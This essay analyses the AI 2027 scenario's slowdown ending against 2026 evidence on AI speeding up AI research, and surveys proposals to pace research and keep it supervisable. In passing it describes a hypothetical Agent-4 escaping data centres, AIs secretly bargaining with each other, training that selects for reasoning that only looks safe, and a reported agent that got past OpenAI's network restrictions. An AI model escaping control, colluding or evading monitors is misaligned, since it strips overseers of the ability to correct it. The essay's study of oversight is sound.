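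OpenBrain is again using weaker AIs to check stronger ones, but this time people have checked the first AI in the chain. This is an improvement on September 2027, though errors can still enter later in the chain. If Safer-3 and Safer-4 each had a 90% chance of getting the right goals from the model before it, the chance that both did would be 81%.

### What has to go right

OpenBrain can build a weaker model without falling behind because it starts with a two-month lead. By December, DeepCent has caught up. With a one-month lead, OpenBrain would probably have fallen behind, and the committee would have found it harder to keep supporting the slowdown.

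OpenBrain regains its lead by absorbing its American rivals' compute. In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. According to AI 2027, this works only because the rivals' leaders cooperate. They bring no lawsuits, accept token payments, and get positions in the merged project.

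Under the Cobb-Douglas formula described earlier, 2.5 times as much compute for experiments would make research about 1.4 times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if the number of AI researchers grew in proportion. OpenBrain's research slowed by a factor of 3.5 when it replaced Agent-4 with Safer-1, so the extra chips could make up for much of the loss but not all. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% by February.

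Oversight recovers only in the United States. DeepCent suspects its model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It picks an alignment method that isn't expected to hurt performance, and the method fails. By July 2028, DeepCent's next model is secretly bargaining with Safer-4 over how to divide the resources of space.

OpenBrain also has to be able to return to readable reasoning after giving it up. A company might choose never to give it up, even without a crisis. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, Elaris Labs experiments with neuralese in 2027 and finds that it makes bad behaviour harder to catch. To protect its reputation for reliability, Elaris works on making its models' written reasoning more efficient instead. But its competitors adopt neuralese, and a company that slows down in that scenario loses the race.

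### Is the ending too hopeful?

*AI 2027* doesn't recommend this path. The race ending was written first, as the most plausible continuation, and the slowdown ending shows what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. *AI 2027* endorses the choice to slow down in October, but it doesn't endorse many of the later decisions and says the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. It describes the ending as muddling through with luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The authors later proposed an international deal for a verified slowdown, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

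Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the ending is even less realistic than *AI 2027* does. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), he writes that the ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and calls it an exercise in hope.

One of Harms's objections is that Agent-4 would foresee the shutdown and escape from OpenBrain's data centres as a precaution. AI 2027 argues that Agent-4 has no need to take that risk, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it seems aligned. This is a good reason for Agent-4 to stay until the vote, but a weaker one afterwards, when it knows that people are investigating it. By then, though, an escape attempt would also be more likely to fail and would confirm their suspicions.

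Harms also expects that a country returning to a weaker model would be overtaken, and that if both countries paused, people would take the models elsewhere and carry on. Harms thinks only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work, and that would be extremely hard to arrange. DeepCent does catch up in the story, so much of this disagreement is about whether the United States could pull ahead again.

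The objection most relevant to oversight is about how OpenBrain arrives at Safer-2. Harms approves of removing neuralese, adding paraphrasers and not training the chain of thought. But a team that keeps trying training methods until a model's thoughts look safe is still selecting for thoughts that look safe. Suppose the team tries 100 methods, of which 5 produce an aligned model, and reading the thoughts exposes 95% of the misaligned ones. About five misaligned models would pass along with the five aligned ones, so a model that passed would have a 51% chance of being aligned. If reading exposed 99%, the chance would rise to 84%.

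AI 2027 partly anticipates this problem. It says that AIs this capable would probably need stronger measures than leaving the chain of thought untrained, and it predicts that researchers will have developed or at least explored such measures by 2027. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging, since tests by OpenAI and UK AISI show that newer models have more control over what they write in their reasoning.

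Another objection is that a model that reasons in English could never reach 20x. One critic argued in late 2025 that such models would not even become superhuman coders. GPT-5, the best model METR had measured by then, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the critic thought progress was slowing. By the critic's central estimate, a superhuman coder that reasoned in English would need about 30,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and far more text than companies could find. If the critic is right, OpenBrain would have to invent a new architecture for Safer-1 that was both powerful and readable.

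Progress since then has undercut this forecast. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they still write out most of their reasoning on long tasks. Nobody has shown that they could speed up research 20x. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the speedup depend on how skilled, fast and numerous the AI researchers are, and written reasoning would reduce it only to the extent that it made them less capable or more expensive to run.

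## April 2025 to December 2026: measured research speed against the scenario

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 1.5x in early 2026. A trial METR ran in early 2025, around the time the story came out, suggested that even this was ambitious. Open-source developers supplied real tasks from their existing projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

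A later trial showed a speedup of roughly 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this understates the true effect, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to do half their work without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

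### Longer forecasts and a grade of 65%

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025. Around the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly less demanding than the story's superhuman coder.

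*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. On quantitative measures, progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which the story fits into 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in training compute and research staff would slow.

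The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. Compute was mostly on schedule. The authors estimated that the speedup AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. This was mainly because they now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story.

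The grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. By July, more data had raised the main figure to about 75%.

By then, their forecasts had begun to move earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than the three forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

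The August update includes a simple way to make such a forecast, which subtracts one from AI's coding speedup and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was 2x at the time, that the remainder would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20x speedup. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model also includes the effect of automation speeding up progress along the way.

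### What staff surveys and code counts can show

The trend in that calculation comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup. Their answers rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. As METR's trial showed, people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. But a constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. If employees always reported twice the true gain, the true gain would still be doubling as fast as the reported one.

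Besides criticizing the sample size and framing of the survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR objected that the answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the results were little evidence about risk either way, and pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely.

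The 4x figure is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AIs or to give them up and have its staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post describes this as very unlikely.

Counting code avoids asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that employees contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and said that this was almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. In a note that some colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold increase implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives:

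researcher speedup = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8x

Research also needs compute for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that research speed is roughly the labour speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by experiment compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8x labour speedup would make research about 1.8x as fast.

However, AI-written code may be wordier, and some of it nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, as METR's trial loosely suggests, Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to around 2x. By the summer of 2026, the indirect evidence therefore pointed to a real but modest speedup.

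### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside estimate of how fast an AI company was improving its models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they saw scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x, and not everyone on the team agreed with the estimate.

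The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A combined index can measure progress for longer than a single benchmark, which stops being informative once models get nearly everything right.

The AI Futures Project assumes that scores on the index rise with the logarithm of effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms. Each point therefore represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If the index's slope doubled, effective compute that had been growing tenfold a year would now be growing a hundredfold a year.

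| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in a year. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and most of the alternative analyses fit the data about as well as METR's main one.

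METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. Claude Mythos Preview, a larger type of model that Anthropic was using internally by early 2026, scored well above its predecessors. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue, as one could from the public models alone, that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. But a jump followed by a smaller acceleration fits well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph that way and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay still thinks the current rate may be about 2x, but that it was nearer 1.5x for much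 of 2026.

The index covers tasks that someone can specify clearly and score. It is weak evidence of how well models choose research directions or do open-ended work. The benchmarks are also getting too easy. TasteVal's test of experiment design comes closer to actual research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the relevant abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

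### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

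Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which it thought could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

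METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Its public Risk Report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company added that the figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in that version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

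### From 2x to "5 months ahead"

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which added to the original pace of 1 gives 1.7. They also concluded that this put the real world 5 months ahead of the scenario.

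The 1.7x is a figure for overall progress, so it compares with about 25x in the story's September 2027, not with the 50x multiplier. By the story's rule for overall progress, the equivalent multiplier *m* is:

(*m* + 1)/2 = 1.7, so *m* = 2.4

The story's multiplier is 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x in January 2027. If it rises steadily in between, it passes 2.4x around September 2026. On that assumption, the real world in November was about two months behind the story, not five months ahead.

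| Conversion of 1.7x overall | Multiplier | When the story gets there | Real world in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*m* + 1)/2 | 2.4x | about September 2026 | 2 months behind |
| The story's rounding, *m*/2 | 3.4x | about February 2027 | 3 months ahead |
| Lifland and colleagues | not given | about April 2027 | 5 months ahead |

The story's multiplier is already 4x in March 2027, which is at least 2x overall by the story's rule, so Lifland and colleagues must be using a different conversion.

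The uncertainty in METR's estimate affects the comparison more than the choice of rule does. With the same 80% share and the (*m* + 1)/2 rule, a total acceleration of 1.3x would match early 2026 in the story, and 3x would match a little after March 2027. So the real world could be most of a year behind the story or several months ahead of it. The baselines also differ slightly, because the story compares AI-assisted research with research that uses no AI newer than 2024, whereas METR's comparison period includes whatever help Anthropic got from its 2025 models.

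At 2.4x speed, research would make three months of human-pace progress in about 38 days. That would give outside reviewers half as long as METR spent at Anthropic. From there, the speed would have to double more than four times to reach 50x.

### Why the authors returned to 2027

The November estimate surprised the team. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup by that month. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Until then Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In the story, OpenBrain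 reaches that point in August 2027.

They also estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AIs would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was their biggest reason for changing their minds, but they checked it against several other methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speedup | mid-2028 |
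| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speedup gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row shows how much a single measurement can shift the forecast dates. The team runs the model many times with different settings and discards the runs that don't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs mostly have AIs with better research taste, so they reach full automation sooner. When the team also required a speedup of only 1.2x in May, the dates moved later because that implied slower growth.

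The rows agree, but they are only partly independent, because most of the data come from Anthropic and some of the methods use METR's estimate directly. Several methods also ignore any further speedup from automation. If those methods are otherwise right, the true date would be earlier than they estimate.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also asks why METR's findings were such a shock, since Anthropic had estimated its own speedup to be at least 1.5x six weeks earlier.

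### How much of the research AI does on its own

A company can move twice as fast while people still direct all the important work, so the speedup alone doesn't show how close it is to the AI-run research in AI 2027. Anthropic has published a graph showing how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

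Such extrapolations assume that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". This is closer to the scenario's January 2027 than to its June 2027, when most of OpenBrain's researchers have nothing useful to add.

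Spending gives some idea of how much AI work each person directs. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI graph, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. OpenAI's actual cost may be about a tenth of that. Even so, dprkay thinks OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings, which could slow the trend unless the models become cheaper to run.

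### Does the acceleration require an enormous labour speedup?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress takes a far larger increase in researchers' speed. Cotra works backwards in steps:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, along with compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour speedup has to be the square of that, or 4x to 9x.
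3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour speedup has to be higher still, maybe 10x.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack emoji polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses the same relationship to reach the opposite conclusion. Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later found the labour speedup they seemed to need too large to believe. If AI makes researchers 7x faster, Greenblatt's formula implies that research goes 7^0.55, or about 2.9, times as fast. Losing 91% of the compute for experiments would cancel that gain, so Anthropic ought to prefer that loss to losing its best AIs. By a similar calculation, it ought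 to prefer firing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply a labour speedup of about 1.3x, and an increase in overall progress of only 10% to 12%.

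Asking people what they would trade is better than asking how many times faster they feel, because they have to consider the work that AI doesn't speed up. But their answers are still guesses about a situation nobody has tried. They also estimate the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than over having no AI, so the full speedup must be larger. Tadepalli expects it to be somewhat above the survey's figure.

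If the labour speedup is that small, something else has to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli suggests compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If that had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would give 1.24x overall progress even if AI helped no more than before. A company also has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. The story's multiplier excludes gains from extra compute, so on this explanation Anthropic would be further behind the story than it appears from the 1.7x figure.

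This is a serious gap in the public case, and METR's redacted evidence may or may not fill it. METR saw data on compute and still attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Given Tadepalli's argument, readers have little way to tell whether METR gave enough weight to experiments.

Google DeepMind's recovery is more evidence against a large effect. Many people, including Tadepalli, had thought it was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to do research with. DeepMind's Gemini 4 models then caught up on many benchmarks, which would be surprising if better internal AIs were already the main factor in who leads. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

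Tadepalli also separates automating AI research from reaching superintelligence. An AI could outdo every human at AI research and still lack the data to become superhuman in fields where results come slowly or are hard to score. METR's report provides no evidence about the step from one to the other. For oversight, the automation of AI research matters more. OpenBrain's best researchers lose their remaining advantage over the AIs in August 2027, and the committee votes on Agent-4 in October, two months before the story's AIs are superhuman at everything else.

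## 2026 proposals and company measures to keep AI research at a supervisable pace

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", or deliberately developing the most capable AIs more slowly than companies could. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to do this. Since then, researchers and companies have proposed or adopted measures that slow the research itself, give outside reviewers better access, keep the AIs' reasoning readable, or make it easier to stop a model.

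### Plan A

The AI 2027 team published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, that same month. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

- AI research continues at a regular pace, with progress every year but no intelligence explosion.
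- Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, except the weights.
- Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI, so that no small group controls it.
- If the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began.

The last principle deals with a danger of any long slowdown. Chips keep accumulating, so if the deal broke down after some years, the new race could start with 10 or 100 times as much compute. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula described earlier, ten times the compute for experiments would make research 2.5 times as fast, or ten times as fast if the number of AI researchers also grew tenfold.

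Plan A would still feel fast to most people. AIs reach the level of top experts in nearly every field by the mid-2030s, and the countries then hold them there while researchers work on alignment. Overseers could spend eleven weeks on a review without missing ten years of progress. Kokotajlo expects that companies will have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different architecture. Some failures may also stay hidden until it's too late to fix them, so researchers can't rely on quick trial and error.

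The team estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, whereas in Plan A the international deal comes first.

### Cutting the compute for AI research

In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their compute on AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops the idea into a more detailed proposal. In its example, a company cuts the share of compute it spends on making AIs more capable from 64% to 19%, while raising the share for customers from 19% to 51% and the share for safety and similar research from 4% to 11%.

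Auditors can enforce a rule like this by counting chips and sorting the work into categories, without having to decide whether a model is safe. This should be much easier than judging research they can barely follow.

A rough calculation shows how far the cut would slow OpenBrain in September 2027. Going from 50% to 10% leaves research with a fifth of its compute. If only the experiments lose compute, the poll-based formula gives:

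0.2^0.4 ≈ 0.53

Research therefore continues at 53% of its original speed. But AI researchers run on chips too, and if the company also cuts the number of AI researchers to a fifth, research slows to 20%.

| Case | Multiplier | Time for a year of progress | Progress during an eleven-week review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 50x | 7 days | 10.5 years |
| Experiments get a fifth of the compute | 26x | 14 days | 5.5 years |
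| AI researchers get a fifth as well | 10x | 37 days | 2.1 years |

The calculation assumes that a formula fitted to guesses about human researchers also works for AIs, that AIs supply all the labour, and that the company doesn't make up for the cut in compute by choosing better experiments. It also compares OpenBrain with human researchers who still have the original amount of compute. Under the scenario's strict definition, both versions of the company would lose compute, and the ratio between them might hardly change.

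Other assumptions give results in the same range. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, counting both experiments and AI researchers. At that rate, a fivefold cut in compute would reduce a 50x research speedup to about 22x. The cut slows research more under the CES formula, in which labour is a poor substitute for compute. With thirty times the normal labour, research would slow by a factor of 4.4, to about 11x, even if the company kept every AI researcher.

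None of these speeds is slow enough for people to supervise comfortably. To slow research from 50x back to March's 4x, OpenBrain would have to cut compute for both experiments and AI researchers by 92%, or compute for experiments alone by 99.8%.

A cap does more good if it starts before AIs have taken over the research. Each new model then arrives later and starts helping to build the next one later, so the delays add up. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. A cap on the share of compute also weakens as a company buys more chips. If its total compute grows fivefold, 10% of the new total equals 50% of the old.

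### Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has already done voluntarily. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

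Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The effect is so small because the rest of the research continues. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. While Anthropic waits to start it, people and existing models keep looking for better algorithms, and in January the company can use whatever they have found. Research loses only six weeks of extra help from the new model.

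For example, suppose Anthropic's current models make its research 2 times as fast and the next one would make it 2.1 times as fast. A delay of 42 days then costs:

42 × (2.1 − 2) = 4.2 days of human-pace progress

At 2.1x, the company makes that up in two days. These numbers are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more complicated, but the example shows how a six-week delay can shrink to a few days. The delay would set the company back more if the new model were a bigger improvement.

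In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is sacrificing more than time, since it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The six extra weeks may also be very valuable if Anthropic uses them to prevent the theft of its model.

Amodei's other proposal targets the feedback loop directly with a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

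| Measure | AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days with each new model | about 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for automating nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute | about a year for the intelligence explosion |

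A 14-day wait slows AI research more than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the takeoff, which it hasn't promised.

In *AI 2027*, a 60- to 90-day wait would have kept Agent-4 from working on its successor until November or December. Agent-5 is ready in November, so reviewers would have had about as long to examine Agent-4 as it took to build Agent-5 in the story. But OpenBrain could have kept using Agent-3, which was speeding up its research 25x in August, enough for about four years of progress in 60 days.

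A company could also try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimate for the 60 to 90 day rule generously assumes that it covers every improvement from January 2027. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer a compute cap, because it slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. They would ideally combine the two.

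### More reviewers with better access

Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its rules cover access to a secure workspace, talks with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

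This could remove some of the delay that slowed the 2026 reviews, because evaluators who are already inside a company when a warning appears don't have to negotiate access and know whom to ask. However, four organisations can read only a little more of the AIs' output than the company's own staff can. They are most useful for questioning assumptions that employees have stopped noticing or that a company would rather not examine.

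Policymakers also need to know when the people in charge of research have stopped directing it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote with many others, recommends that companies report how much of their research AIs do and whether they use AIs for high-stakes research decisions. Anthropic has reported that in August, AIs completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If OpenBrain had reported such figures in AI 2027, Congress could have learned what was happening without waiting for a leak.

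Under Plan A, companies would publish their research for anyone to examine, so many more people would review it. That would help people judge the work as long as it remained simple enough for experts to follow, but in AI 2027 it is too complex for them by September 2027.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the 20% compute overhead and Pachocki's caveat that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

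If that 20% came out of the compute for experiments, research would slow by about 9% under the Cobb-Douglas formula. If it also reduced the number of AI researchers, research would slow by 20%. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up 71% of its research speed to get readable reasoning back, so monitoring reasoning while people can still read it would slow research much less.

OpenAI also tests how easy its models are to monitor, during training and before release, but these tests protect people only if the company is willing to act on a bad result.

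A firm rule against neuralese would protect this readability better. Larsen and Dean mention it as a safeguard that slows development by making companies use their compute less efficiently, so competitors would have to follow the same rule. They also warn that a company could break such a rule on undisclosed hardware.

### Staged reviews and a faster stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail what happens at each stage.

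During research, OpenAI keeps models away from the internet and monitors everything they do, because it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. A safety review has to approve both the model and its safeguards before employees can use it in their work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. The model and its safeguards have to pass another review before OpenAI can release it to the public.

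Reviews like this put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas at OpenBrain it falls on those who want to stop. But OpenAI still decides for itself, with a board committee overseeing the process. Amodei would let the government block internal training and deployment as well as public releases.

OpenAI also wants companies to provide structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as an aspiration and says safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

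On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI published those guidelines, an agent that was meant to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the attempt.

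Monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. This was its second pause in two months. In August, it had announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest planned model and put its largest planned training run on hold.

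OpenAI has since described a faster way to carry out such decisions. Its *Control Room* presents a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision, even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into the program. If Control Room itself breaks down, frontier models stop producing output.

This greatly improves people's ability to stop a model, but someone still has to decide to stop it. To a copy of Agent-4 thinking at 50 times human speed, 35 seconds would be like half an hour and 2.5 hours would be like five days. As with OpenBrain's emergency shutdown system, it helps to decide in advance which alarms will trigger a stop. OpenAI already stops a training job automatically when monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

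### Would slowing down help rivals?

Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenBrain's leaders make a similar argument for keeping Agent-4, as DeepCent is two months behind.

Parrack replies that the American lead of a few months matters less than the country's ninefold advantage in compute. Suppose a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and both use half of theirs for research. If their AIs are equally capable, the American company could cut its research share to about 14% and still progress as fast as its rival. It could therefore keep pace under a 15% cap, but would be somewhat slower under a 10% cap.

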